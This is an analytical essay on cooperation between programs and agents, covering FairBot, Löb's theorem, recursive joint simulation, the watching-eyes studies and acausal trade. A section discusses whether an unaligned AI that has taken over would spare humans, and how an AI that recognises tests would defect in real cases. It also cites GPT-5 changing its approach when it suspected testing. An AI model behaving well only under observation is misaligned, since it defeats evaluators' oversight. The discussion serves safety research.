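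FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could safely have defected and got 3. Oesterheld's grounded program does the same. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against programs that always cooperate. The additional check requires stronger axioms, because proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects means proving that FairBot's search for a proof will fail, and Peano arithmetic can't do this without assuming its own consistency.

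*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) argues that no program can defect while its FairBot partner cooperates. If a program were going to print "defect", its partner would never have found a proof that the program would cooperate. This answers a causal theorist who might say that a FairBot in a separate room should print "defect" at the last moment, since its partner has already settled on cooperating.

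### How long the proofs have to be

FairBot as Barasz and colleagues define it may search forever, so it can't run on a real computer. Critch gave it a limit of k characters per proof. A very small k makes both programs defect, because neither can write down a proof of anything useful. To show that a large k makes them cooperate, Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₙ for "there is a proof of at most n characters". Roughly, if the system can prove that

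□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

and f(k) grows fast enough, then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. When the system can write and check proofs efficiently, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. Writing down the number k takes about that many digits, and the rest of the argument stays the same length however large k is. Here p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" and f(k) is k itself, so there is plenty of room. The two limits don't have to be equal. Any two agents that cooperate on finding a short enough proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other once both limits are high enough.

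Nobody has calculated how high the limit must be. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, along with proving a step in Critch's derivation for a specific proof system. But in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify, for one concrete set of axioms, that two such programs cooperate whenever the limit is large enough.

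Duclaux and colleagues also found that the method may fail when a program cooperates only because its own search for a proof found nothing. A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, but when a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing, proving that none exists may take more than k characters. In one of their examples, a program cooperates with everyone except one named opponent. It looks for a proof that it is facing that opponent, finds none, and cooperates. A FairBot with the same limit may be unable to prove that the program will cooperate, and so defect against it. Whether it does depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

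### Prediction without the other's code

Simulation and proof both require the partner's program, or at least an exact description of it. Without one of these, an agent has to rely on predictions. Suppose each agent can consult a predictor that gives the correct probability that the other will cooperate, even though the other is consulting it too. The predictor's answers then have to be consistent with what the agents do after hearing them.

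Sometimes no definite prediction can be correct. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* discusses an agent that does the opposite of what it predicts its opponent will do. When it meets its copy, both defect if they predict cooperation, and both cooperate if they predict defection. Reflective oracles, a theoretical model of such predictors, avoid this contradiction by giving random answers.

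Sometimes more than one prediction is consistent. Suppose two agents each cooperate with exactly the probability that they predict for the other. A prediction of 100% for both would be correct, but so would 0% or 37%. An agent called NicerBot removes this ambiguity by cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the one it predicts, up to 100%. When two NicerBots meet, each has to be more likely to cooperate than the other, which is impossible unless both are already at 100%, so both cooperate.

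But NicerBot isn't a best response to itself, as *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes. Suppose you face a NicerBot and cooperate with probability x. It cooperates with probability x + m, up to a maximum of 1, so you get

- 3(x + m) − x = 2x + 3m if x is below 1 − m, and
- 3 − x if x is above 1 − m.

Your payoff rises until x reaches 1 − m and falls after that, so you do best by cooperating with probability 1 − m. This gets you 2 + m, compared with 2 for always cooperating. With a margin of 0.01 the gain is only 0.01, but that still gives each player a reason to use a different program.

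The flaw is in how NicerBot adds its generosity. An agent that cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise matches the prediction has the same payoff formula as the grounded simulator, so always cooperating is a best response to it when e is at most 2/3. Even with that fixed, NicerBot has no obvious extension that would exploit unconditional cooperators as PrudentBot does, and it doesn't look like something a general theory of decision would recommend.

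*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* proposes a richer kind of prediction, in which each player receives a string of letters. The first letter is the other player's move, the second is what the other player predicts about the recipient, and so on. The string may stop at any point or be empty. The procedure for finding consistent predictions starts by giving an empty string to a randomly chosen player and recording its move. It then gives that move to the other player as a prediction, records the reply, and keeps alternating. The long-run frequencies of moves and strings become the predictions.

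In this set-up, a counterpart of FairBot cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise copies the first letter. Two such programs cooperate forever. Against a constant defector, the program cooperates at most once, and a single move doesn't affect the long-run payoff, so the defector gains nothing. The empty string serves the same purpose as outright cooperation in a grounded simulation, without lowering the payoff by e. A more elaborate program is the counterpart of PrudentBot.

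Much of this remains unsolved. The proposal isn't fully formal and covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma. In other games, a tiny change of strategy can make the outcome jump, so there may be no equilibrium. The most serious objection, raised by a commenter, is that real agents have no such predictor and would have to produce the predictions themselves. Each would also need to be sure that the other was following the same scheme, since a cheat could copy faithfully when the string is finite and defect when it is infinite. To rule this out, the agents would have to prove things about each other much as FairBots do, and they could then use those proofs to cooperate directly.

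Levine suggests logical induction as a way for agents to make their own predictions. It assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved, and revises those probabilities as more proofs come in. An agent could use it to estimate how an unfamiliar program will behave before proving anything about it. But nobody has shown that two agents who predict each other in this way would end up cooperating.

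### Whether arguments are cheaper than simulations

Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that proof can take less. They admit that a program that tries every string in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer, but the theorem holds whatever the search order. If both programs try the argument from Löb's theorem first, they can stop almost at once, while the grounded simulator has to run a chain of simulations that gets longer as e shrinks.

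This is right, but it leaves out the work of finding the argument. Somebody has to write the proof and put it at the front of the list, and it has to fit the details of both programs. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that checking gets slower the more the two programs are allowed to differ. A chain of nine simulations also doesn't take much computation, and with the running payoffs it already limits the loss to a defector to 0.1.

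The information each method requires matters more. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone who has the network can run it. For such partners, simulation is the practical choice if the code is available. But an argument can sometimes work without the code. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each has a settled policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. The statement is circular and enforces nothing, but it can be self-fulfilling if both institutions really have that policy.

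It is uncertain whether Löb's theorem supports this kind of informal reasoning. Filan treats the proofs as stand-ins for well-founded beliefs and hopes that something like the theorem also holds for beliefs. Oesterheld also reads the results somewhat metaphorically. Critch and colleagues extend the results to agents that act at random, but those agents still need a strict proof that the other will cooperate with at least a certain probability.

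The agents don't have to agree on a method beforehand. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a grounded simulator and a FairBot cooperate with each other. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains a simpler case, in which the prover looks for a proof that the simulator will cooperate if the prover does. Such a proof is easy to find, because the simulator either cooperates outright or copies the prover's action.

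### The other self-fulfilling prediction

If a circular argument can bring about cooperation, it may equally well bring about defection. Barasz and colleagues grant that for two FairBots, both outcomes look consistent at first sight. The two cooperate because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only if it finds none. Oesterheld observes that the logic does not depend on which outcome is better. If one swaps the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code, the same theorem guarantees that two copies will defect.

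The swapped program does worse than FairBot, although it sounds more generous because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. With the running payoffs, two copies of it get 0 each, while two FairBots get 2 each. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it also loses to FairBot. Swapping the labels in a proof leaves its length unchanged, so a program and its swapped version must make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and get 3, while the swapped program cooperates and gets −1.

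The same difficulty arises without proofs. The string-reading counterpart of FairBot cooperates when the prediction is empty. If it defected then, two copies would defect forever, and every prediction would be correct. Perfectly accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, and neither does a willingness to return cooperation, as Mintoff pointed out about Gauthier's constrained maximisers. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* concludes that an agent can't form its beliefs first and consult its goals afterwards. The part of the agent that looks for consistent predictions needs the possible outcomes ranked by preference, so that it tries the best one first.

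Two agents with no contact would each have to adopt such a rule independently. In the example game, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to try first. If different ways to cooperate favour different agents, their lists of outcomes to try may begin differently, and each may then look first for a prediction that the other will not fulfil.

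## Allow for agents who do not know whether they are observed

If my partner simulates me before choosing, a copy of me with the same information decides whether to cooperate, and my partner responds to what the copy does. I can't rule out that I am the copy, so I don't know whether my partner is observing me. This uncertainty is why Neal thought that even CDT could recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

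### The deterrence threshold

Suppose defecting gains me G if nobody is observing and loses me L if somebody is. If the chance of observation is q, then defecting rather than refraining is worth

(1 − q)G − qL,

which is negative when

q > G/(G + L).

With the running payoffs and a partner who cooperates unless it sees me defect, an unobserved defection gets me 3 instead of 2, so G is 1. An observed one gets me 0 instead of 2, so L is 2. I should therefore refrain from defecting when the chance of observation exceeds 1/3.

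This figure equals the link strength that cooperation required earlier, but here, as with translucent players, my act causes the other's response. An agent who cooperates because somebody may be watching doesn't need a view on Newcomb's problem, just as a motorist doesn't need one to slow down for a possible speed camera. A follower of CDT ignores a prediction that is already complete, but she has to consider the chance that the prediction is still under way and that she is part of it.

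The agent also has to care about the response even if it is only a copy. Kovarik and colleagues contrast their work with a 2004 thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which simulators try to make a villain called Dr. Evil cooperate by threatening to torture his simulated copies. That threat does not work on an agent who cares only about the real world, as a designer might well instruct an AI agent to do. Such an agent will still cooperate if it thinks its choice in the simulation will affect what happens outside.

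The chance of being in a simulation differs from the chance that somebody runs one. Suppose you simulate me in one game out of three and copy the simulated move, and in the other two games you simply defect. Over three games I have to choose four times, three times for real and once in a simulation. Defecting saves me 1 on each of the three real occasions and costs me 3 on the simulated one, so I break even. You run a simulation in 1/3 of the games, but I am in one on only 1/4 of the occasions when I choose. (The rule still holds, because a simulated cooperator pays nothing real, which makes L equal to 3.)

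Counting occasions in this way is contentious because philosophers disagree about what probability an agent should assign to being one copy rather than another when both have the same information.

### Recursive joint simulation

Kovarik and colleagues analyse a set-up in which this disagreement hardly matters. Two agents are about to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Before they choose, a device that has both their programs simulates the game and shows them the result on a screen.

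With a single simulation, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. If the simulated agents have no screen of their own, an agent who sees a result knows that it is itself real, and it defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they can't bring about real cooperation by cooperating themselves.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, and likewise the agents in any simulation that they watch. To stop the chain from going on forever, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of refusing each time. The game then runs as follows:

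1. The device starts simulations within simulations until it refuses.
2. The deepest pair of agents sees an empty screen and chooses.
3. The pair one level up sees that result and chooses.
4. This continues up to the real pair, which sees every earlier result. Only its choice determines the payoffs.

A pair that sees seven results can't tell whether it is the real pair or one whose choice will appear as the eighth result on somebody else's screen.

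Let p be the chance that the device agrees to run another simulation. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the agents are in effect playing a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p.

The first step compares two kinds of repeated game. In the first, players receive payoffs in every round, multiplied by 1 − p to keep the totals on the original scale. If we number the rounds from 0, the players reach round k with probability pᵏ, so its payoff has weight pᵏ(1 − p) in the expected total. In the second, only the last round's payoff counts, and round k is the last with probability pᵏ(1 − p). Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

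The second step is to treat the chain of simulations as a series of rounds, in which the deepest pair plays first and the real pair plays last. In every round the players know what happened in earlier rounds but not whether there will be another, exactly as in the repeated game where only the last round's payoff counts.

Cooperation can now be an equilibrium. Suppose each agent defects if its screen shows a defection and cooperates otherwise. If I defect, then with probability 1 − p I am real and gain 1. With probability p I am simulated, the pairs above me see my defection and defect too, and I lose 2. So I should cooperate when p exceeds 1/3. The same threshold applies to deterrence and to cooperation between players who meet indefinitely. As with the grounded simulator, an average of half a simulation is enough. If the device agrees 99% of the time, my expected gain from defecting is 0.01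 and my expected loss is 1.98.

### The view from inside

That calculation assumed that an agent can put a number on being real. Suppose you wake up in front of a screen showing m results. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the chance that you are n levels below reality is

pⁿ(1 − p),

however large m is. The chance that you are real is therefore always 1 − p. Seeing a long history tells you nothing about how many pairs are above you, just as a player in a repeated game can't infer from the number of past rounds how many are to come.

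The usual dispute about copies arises when an agent could face the same situation more than once without remembering it, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Here, only one pair in the chain sees exactly m results. You know m when you choose, so no copy at another level is in your situation, and the two most common methods of assigning probabilities agree.

A third method gives a different answer, but it also gives odd answers in ordinary repeated games. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two. A player who uses this method and sees that it is the first round would put the chance of a second round at 1/3 instead of 1/2.

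### Good and bad equilibria

Repeated games are known for having too many equilibria, and recursive joint simulation has all the same ones. If p is high enough, the agents can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each agent more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the running game, this means any feasible payoffs above 0 for both players. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

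Some of these divisions are very unfair. Kovarik and colleagues mention a threat to defect permanently unless the other agent accepts exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Suppose I demand much more, and insist that you cooperate while I defect whenever the number on the screen ends in a digit from 0 to 5, and that we both cooperate otherwise. If the device agrees 99% of the time, you expect about 0.16 and I expect about 2.6. You would still accept, because refusing gets you 0.

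In other games, simulation can also support outcomes that are worse for everyone than the equilibria of the original game. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice because people would delegate their decisions to agents that the device can simulate only if they expected to gain. That is a reasonable safeguard against outcomes worse than the status quo, but it doesn't protect anybody from an offer of 0.16.

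The device must also have no known limit on how many simulations it runs. If agents know it never runs more than ten, an agent who sees ten results knows that it is real and defects. An agent who sees nine can work this out, so it has no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies to every lower number, down to an agent who sees an empty screen. An uncertain limit avoids this. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each simulation and will lose patience at some unknown point.

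### Generosity when a meeting may not be the last

People face a similar uncertainty even when no simulation is involved, because they seldom know that they will never meet someone again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, used a computer model to study how natural selection would act under this uncertainty. The program randomly paired the 500 agents in each generation. Some pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma once and others played it repeatedly. Each agent got an unreliable cue about which kind of game it was in, then either played tit for tat or defected throughout. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

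An agent in this model can mistakenly cooperate in a one-off game, which wastes a single favour, or mistakenly defect in a repeated game, which loses it the benefits of a whole relationship.

In the first set of simulations, agents judged the evidence as accurately as possible, and only their willingness to cooperate could evolve. At first, they almost never cooperated when they believed a game was one-off. In one set of runs, half the games were one-off, a favour gave the recipient three times what the giver lost (as in the running payoffs), and an agent who believed a game was one-off had a 16% chance of being wrong. Agents with that belief evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time when they lasted ten. When the chance of being wrong was only 7%, they still cooperated 47% of the time if repeated games averaged ten rounds.

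The deterrence threshold explains why. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, defecting throughout a five-round game gets you 3 instead of 10, so L is 7 and the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. A 16% chance of being wrong exceeds that. For ten rounds L is 17 and the threshold is 5.6%, and even a 7% chance is above that. The rule doesn't predict the exact rates, since under it every agent would cooperate in all three cases.

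In the second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before concluding that a game was one-off could evolve, and they became very hard to convince. With the same modest benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of one-off games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

Delton and colleagues conclude that generosity towards strangers may be a by-product of selection for exchanging favours. Their model shows that this could happen without reputation or group selection. But agents in the model are uncertain about whether they will meet again. The paper suggests, but does not simulate, that the same reasoning applies to an agent who believes its partner won't observe a defection. The evolved habit also suits the mixture of games in which it evolved, so an agent that moved to a world where almost every encounter was one-off would go on being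 generous to its own detriment.

### Watching eyes

Psychologists have tested whether people cooperate more when they feel watched. In *Nobody's watching?* (2005), Haley and Fessler found that people playing an anonymous game on a computer were more generous when the screen showed stylised eyes.

Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, tested this idea in a university coffee room. The 48 members of a psychology department could pay for their drinks through an honesty box, and nobody was likely to see whether they did. For ten weeks, the picture on the price notice alternated between eyes and flowers. People paid 2.76 times as much per litre of milk consumed in the weeks with eyes. Payments rose every time the picture changed from flowers to eyes and fell every time it changed back. The result is striking, but it comes from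 only ten weekly totals in one room.

Later evidence was less favourable. Nettle and colleagues (2013) found that images of eyes seemed to make people more likely to give something but did not increase the average amount. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence for either effect in two meta-analyses. One covered the amount given in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and the other covered whether people gave anything in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 (Fradera, 2016, *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity*). *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) failed to replicate the watching-eyes effect.

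Nettle defended the coffee-room result in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022). He pointed out that the sceptical meta-analysis excluded field studies like his by design, and suggested that he and his colleagues might have found circumstances in which the effect is real, even if it is fragile in laboratory games. He is right that more laboratory games can't settle this; it would take more field studies like his.

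Pictures of eyes may be better at discouraging bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that such pictures reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. They note that in systematic reviews, security cameras reduced crime by only 16%. The two figures probably concern different kinds of misconduct, so they are weak evidence that pictures deter people better than cameras do.

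Real observers have a clearer effect. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results covering 788,164 people. The overall correlation between being observable and behaving generously was small (0.14). It was 0.35 when somebody was present purely to watch, but 0.10 when people merely had a sense of being watched. It was also higher when others could respond to a participant's decision later in the experiment (0.25) than when they could not (0.12).

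This is roughly what we would expect from deterrence. A picture of eyes doesn't change the chance that anyone will see you, so someone who estimated that chance well would ignore it. But deterrence doesn't explain everything Bradley and colleagues found. Fellow participants, who could often reward or punish, had less effect than onlookers who could not. In some of these studies the onlookers stood directly behind the participants, so embarrassment may have mattered as much as any expected loss.

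Capraro and Halpern cited studies of watching eyes to support their view that people in anonymous experiments feel translucent. The meta-analyses leave that part of their case weak.

### Whether an AI would behave well in case it is in a simulation

Some writers hope that uncertainty about whether it is being observed could restrain an AI that doesn't share human goals. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and develops it into a detailed proposal.

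Matolcsi proposes a plan for a future in which humanity has settled a large part of the universe after building a superintelligent AI that shares its values. Humanity would spend a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build such an AI. In some of these simulations, an AI with other goals takes over. If it leaves the humans unharmed and commits to protecting them permanently, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before making the commitment, it can expect at most a server to run on.

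An AI that has just taken over the real Earth would know that somebody might run such simulations. Sparing the humans loses it one planet if it is real and gains it ten if it is simulated, so G is 1 and L is 10. An AI that values planets equally should therefore spare the humans if it thinks the chance of being in one of these simulations is above 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that mainly wants to survive should spare them at an even lower probability, because it values continued existence far more than an extra planet.

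The AI has to commit early because it may later become intelligent enough to find out that it is real. By then it will already have changed its own code so that it can't harm the humans. An evidential reasoner facing her twin has to commit early for the same reason.

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on a distant future. Developers test AI systems before releasing them, so an AI that sees an opportunity to seize power, or is invited by another AI to join a rebellion, may suspect a test. This uncertainty affects the AI's decision only if it would benefit from a real rebellion. Some proponents add that the AI does better by cooperating even outside a test, because a real rebellion would provoke a damaging conflict. If so, the AI would have no reason to rebel even if it knew that nobody was testing it.

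### Telling a test from reality

Deterrence works only where the agent can't distinguish a test from a real opportunity. Suppose an AI gains 1 by defecting in a real case and loses 2 by defecting in a test, so defecting benefits it on average only if the chance of a test is below 1/3. If half of its apparent opportunities to defect are tests and it can't tell which, it is deterred. Now suppose it recognises some tests and never mistakes a real case for a test. It behaves well in the tests it recognises. Once it recognises more than half of the tests, the chance of a test among the remaining cases falls below 1/3, and it defects in every real case. If 90% of the opportunities were tests, it would have to recognise more than 94% of them before deterrence failed.

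Good conduct in tests is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will behave when it is sure it isn't being tested. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a highly capable AI would be sure when it wasn't being tested. It cites a finding by the evaluator METR that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly.

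Matolcsi replies that the objection applies to simulations built with today's technology, but his simulators would be vastly more advanced than the young AI they were trying to fool. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could use real planets, where life would evolve and build an AI while they watched.

Kovarik and colleagues think the useful question is which agents one can simulate convincingly. An AI perceives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a simulator could in principle supply, but the difficulty of doing so depends on the task. They imagine Alice and Bob, who each want to give to a charity if the other does, and who authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each sends Cecile a program that reads a list of earlier simulated donations and returns an amount. If her computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its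 answer will be the real donation. If the programs had to make the payments themselves from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

So recursive joint simulation is most practical for agents with narrow tasks and little contact with the outside world, and least practical for agents like an AI that has taken over a planet.

### What the observers want

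An AI that believes it may be in a simulation still has to guess what would please the simulators. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the AI would have no particular reason to think they cared about humans. Matolcsi answers that anyone simulating Earth just as it builds its first powerful AI is probably a descendant of a civilisation like ours. The simulators might be humans whose AI shares their values, or an AI that replaced its makers, but the humans have at least as much reason to be interested in this moment. Predicting what they would reward also resembles what the AI did in training, when it learned which actions people approve of. Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that such an AI might read it and take it as evidence.

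Different observers may also want opposite things. If Anyone Builds It compares the argument to Pascal's wager, since an AI could equally imagine an alien who would be upset if it *didn't* kill the humans. Suppose the AI assigns probability a to observers who would give it ten planets for sparing humans and probability b to observers who would give it ten for killing them. Sparing them is worthwhile when 10(a − b) exceeds the chance that the AI is in the real world. If a is 20% and b is 10%, then 10(a − b) is 1 and that chance is at most 70%, so the AI should spare them. If b rises to 15%, 10(a − b) falls to 0.5 and the chance could be as high as 65%, so the AI may do better by killing them.

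The wager therefore fails if observers with the opposite wish are nearly as likely as friendly ones, but being able to imagine such an observer is not enough. Matolcsi has given a reason to expect simulators who care about humans, and the objection includes no comparable reason to expect its alien. However, this supports the claimed direction of the AI's incentive more than its claimed size.

### The stakes outside

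*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that any such risk would be tiny compared with the value of the resources humans control, which would be especially useful to an AI at the start of its expansion. Matolcsi counts the AI's loss from leaving Earth alone as one planet out of a universe. But if doing so delayed the AI's expansion enough to lose it 100 planets, G would be 100, and an offer of ten planets would be enough only if the AI was at least 91% sure it was in a friendly simulation. The simulators could offer more, but their resources are limited too.

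How much they would have to offer depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Let w be the share that do, and suppose each of them runs k simulations with a reward of ten planets. For every 1 − w real AIs that take over there are then kw simulated ones. If an AI treats itself as equally likely to be any of them, and sparing the humans costs a real one a single planet, it should spare them when

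10k > (1 − w)/w.

The left-hand side is the total number of planets that each successful civilisation must be ready to give away. This number must be more than one if half of all civilisations succeed, and more than 99 if 1% do.

Matolcsi also reports a much more pessimistic estimate from Soares, who suspects that humanity's success or failure is already close to settled. If success requires 75 independent coin tosses to all land the right way, the survivors would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets. Soares said that at those odds they could hardly secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad, and adds that the relevant civilisations include those that resembled ours 200 years ago but have since diverged.

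Soares also doubts that the survivors could work out what an AI in another world wants, since it might value paperclips, giant gold obelisks or anything else. Matolcsi replies that they only have to reward each simulated AI with something it wants, and the real one will cooperate because it can't tell whether it is simulated. A stronger objection is that there are far more possible AIs than anyone could simulate, so an AI with a particular history should doubt that it is one of those simulated. The answer is that the AI doesn't know which histories really occur either, so the details of its own are equally surprising whether it is real or simulated. Whether that answer works depends on how an agent should assign probabilities to its own location, and the agents here don't have the numbered screens that made this question harmless in recursive joint simulation.

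The simulators also need a reason to reward the AI. By the time they are rich enough to do so, the AIs that took over elsewhere have already made their choices, so giving a planet to a simulated AI can't save anybody in those worlds. Soares suspects that the survivors would rather spend their resources on themselves. Matolcsi says that he would give the reward, and that a few people who felt the same would be enough. The AI can follow CDT throughout, because if it is in a simulation, its good behaviour causes its reward. The humans are in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker, who has reached town and must decide whether to pay the driver, except that they have never met the driver.

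## Find a trade with an agent that will never be met

In most of the cases so far, I knew that my partner existed. An agent looking for an acausal trade may not know this, because its partner may be too far away for light ever to travel between them, or may not exist for another million years. The agent has to infer from general knowledge whether it has a partner, what that partner wants, and whether the partner thinks about agents like this one.

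The agent must also care about what happens in places it can never visit. People often do, as when they give money to strangers overseas or wish that people who died centuries ago had suffered less.

### Working out a trade

In a standard example, one agent, Ada, values only space, and another, Ben, values only time. Ada lives in a world with little space and plenty of time, and Ben lives in a world with the opposite mixture. With the same effort, Ada can produce either space worth 1 to her or time worth 3 to Ben, and Ben's position mirrors hers. If each works for the other, each gets value worth 3 instead of 1.

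To decide whether to work for Ben, Ada goes through four steps:

1. She estimates the chance that someone like Ben exists. She has never seen such an agent, but she can ask how agents arise and what goals they tend to have.
2. She works out what he wants, and how likely he is to work out what she wants.
3. She estimates how strongly his choice depends on hers, either because he reasons as she does or because he predicts agents like her.
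4. She checks that she can serve him more cheaply than he can serve himself.

The last step rules out more trades than one might expect. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. For every ton the queen turns into staples, she loses as much as the king gains, so a trade would leave neither better off.

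Ada gives up 1 for certain. If the chance that Ben exists is e, and the link between their choices if he does is d, then working for him is worthwhile when

3 × e × d > 1.

| Chance that a suitable partner exists (e) | Link needed (d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 or less | no link is strong enough |

This assumes that Ben knows what Ada wants. If he guesses correctly only 80% of the time and his mistakes are worthless to her, his help is worth 2.4 on average instead of 3. d then has to exceed 0.83 if e is 0.5.

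The trade looks better to an agent that chooses its policy before it knows which kind of world it will live in. Suppose each world is equally likely to be rich in space or in time. If Ada always works for herself, she gets 3 in a space-rich world and 1 in a time-rich one, or 2 on average. If she and Ben both produce whatever is easiest in their own worlds, she gets 3 whenever her world is rich in space and another 3 whenever Ben's is, or 3 on average. An updateless agent would adopt that policy and stick to it even after learning that its own world is better suited to producing what the other agent wants.

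### Helping someone other than your benefactor

Ada and Ben match each other unusually well. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) argues that cooperation doesn't require such a match. As in the case of Alice, Bob and Carol, the person I have reason to help may not be the one who helps me, and my benefactor never has to learn that I helped.

Drescher supports this with an example of acting for the sake of something one can't cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic. A past state of it has property P if the laws of physics imply, given that state, that Drescher's right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had property P, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change the past, but it would be silly to keep his hand down because the past is fixed.

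A causal theorist can answer that P is only a roundabout description of the raised hand, whereas another person's choice is a separate event. The example shows that "I can't change it" is a bad reason for doing nothing, but not that I should treat a stranger's choice as I would treat P. Drescher's argument for cooperation relies on the stronger assumption that both players can find the correct answer and know this about each other. He said he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of less rational players, and left the question open.

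Oesterheld extends the idea of indirect help to a ladder of players, each of whom can help only the next. With the same payoffs as before, each can give up 1 so that the next player gets 3. No player can repay the one who helped her, so reputation is useless even if they play repeatedly. But a player who doesn't know her position can reason that someone below her probably faces the same choice, and that if she helps, that player probably does too.

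This breaks down if the players know their positions. The player on the bottom rung has no reason to help because nobody helps that player, and cooperation unravels from there, as it did when agents knew the limit on simulations. Players who had committed to helping before learning their positions, or who were already updateless, would still help.

Oesterheld applies this to a powerful civilisation that comes across a primitive one and could easily seize its resources. The primitive civilisation has nothing to offer in return for being spared. But if the powerful civilisation doesn't know whether a stronger one exists, its decision to spare the primitive one is evidence that any stronger civilisation will spare it too. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason to spare others.

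I can't expect to receive help under a rule that exempts me from giving it, because agents who reason as I do would exempt themselves too. Oesterheld has a player called Dennis consider the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis's reason for liking this policy applies only to Dennis, and a player called Dana who reasoned the same way would exempt Dana instead. Oesterheld thinks one can safely leave out only agents who don't cooperate on acausal grounds at all, because leaving them out gives no cooperator a reason to fear exclusion.

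### Weak links in a large universe

Drescher had dealings between people in mind. Oesterheld thinks correlated choice seldom matters on Earth, because there are comparatively few agents and they can usually reward or punish one another. In 2017 he applied the idea to the universe as a whole, citing the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that a spatially infinite universe was the simplest and most popular model. If the universe is infinite, e is close to 1 for almost any partner one could describe, and the difficulty is with d.

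Oesterheld's main example is someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 to her, or help build a happy and inventive society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. One of those agents may live in a fascinating but miserable world, where that agent could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what it values. If the two reason alike, each should serve the other's goals.

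Oesterheld argues that the number of distant strangers makes up for how little they reason like me. Suppose 99.99% of agents have no link with me, but a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if I do. If I cooperate, I should then expect ten million more cooperators than if I don't.

A larger universe also contains more agents hoping for help, so the figure is less significant than it seems. If a billion agents each help one other agent chosen at random, I receive one gift on average, and my cooperating raises the chance of it by only 0.01. With the payoffs from the running example, that increase is worth 0.03 to me, but I give up 1 by cooperating.

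Numbers do matter if many agents share my goals and we want those goals achieved anywhere, not just where we live. Suppose M agents, including me, value space, and another M value time. My choice has a link of d with everyone else's. If I cooperate, I should expect dM more of the time-lovers to do so, which is worth 3dM by my standards. But I give up 1, and so do another d(M − 1) of the agents who share my goals. Cooperating is worthwhile when 3dM > 1 + d(M − 1), which simplifies to

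d > 1/(2M + 1).

With one agent on each side this is the familiar 1/3. With a thousand on each side, d needs to be only about 0.0005.

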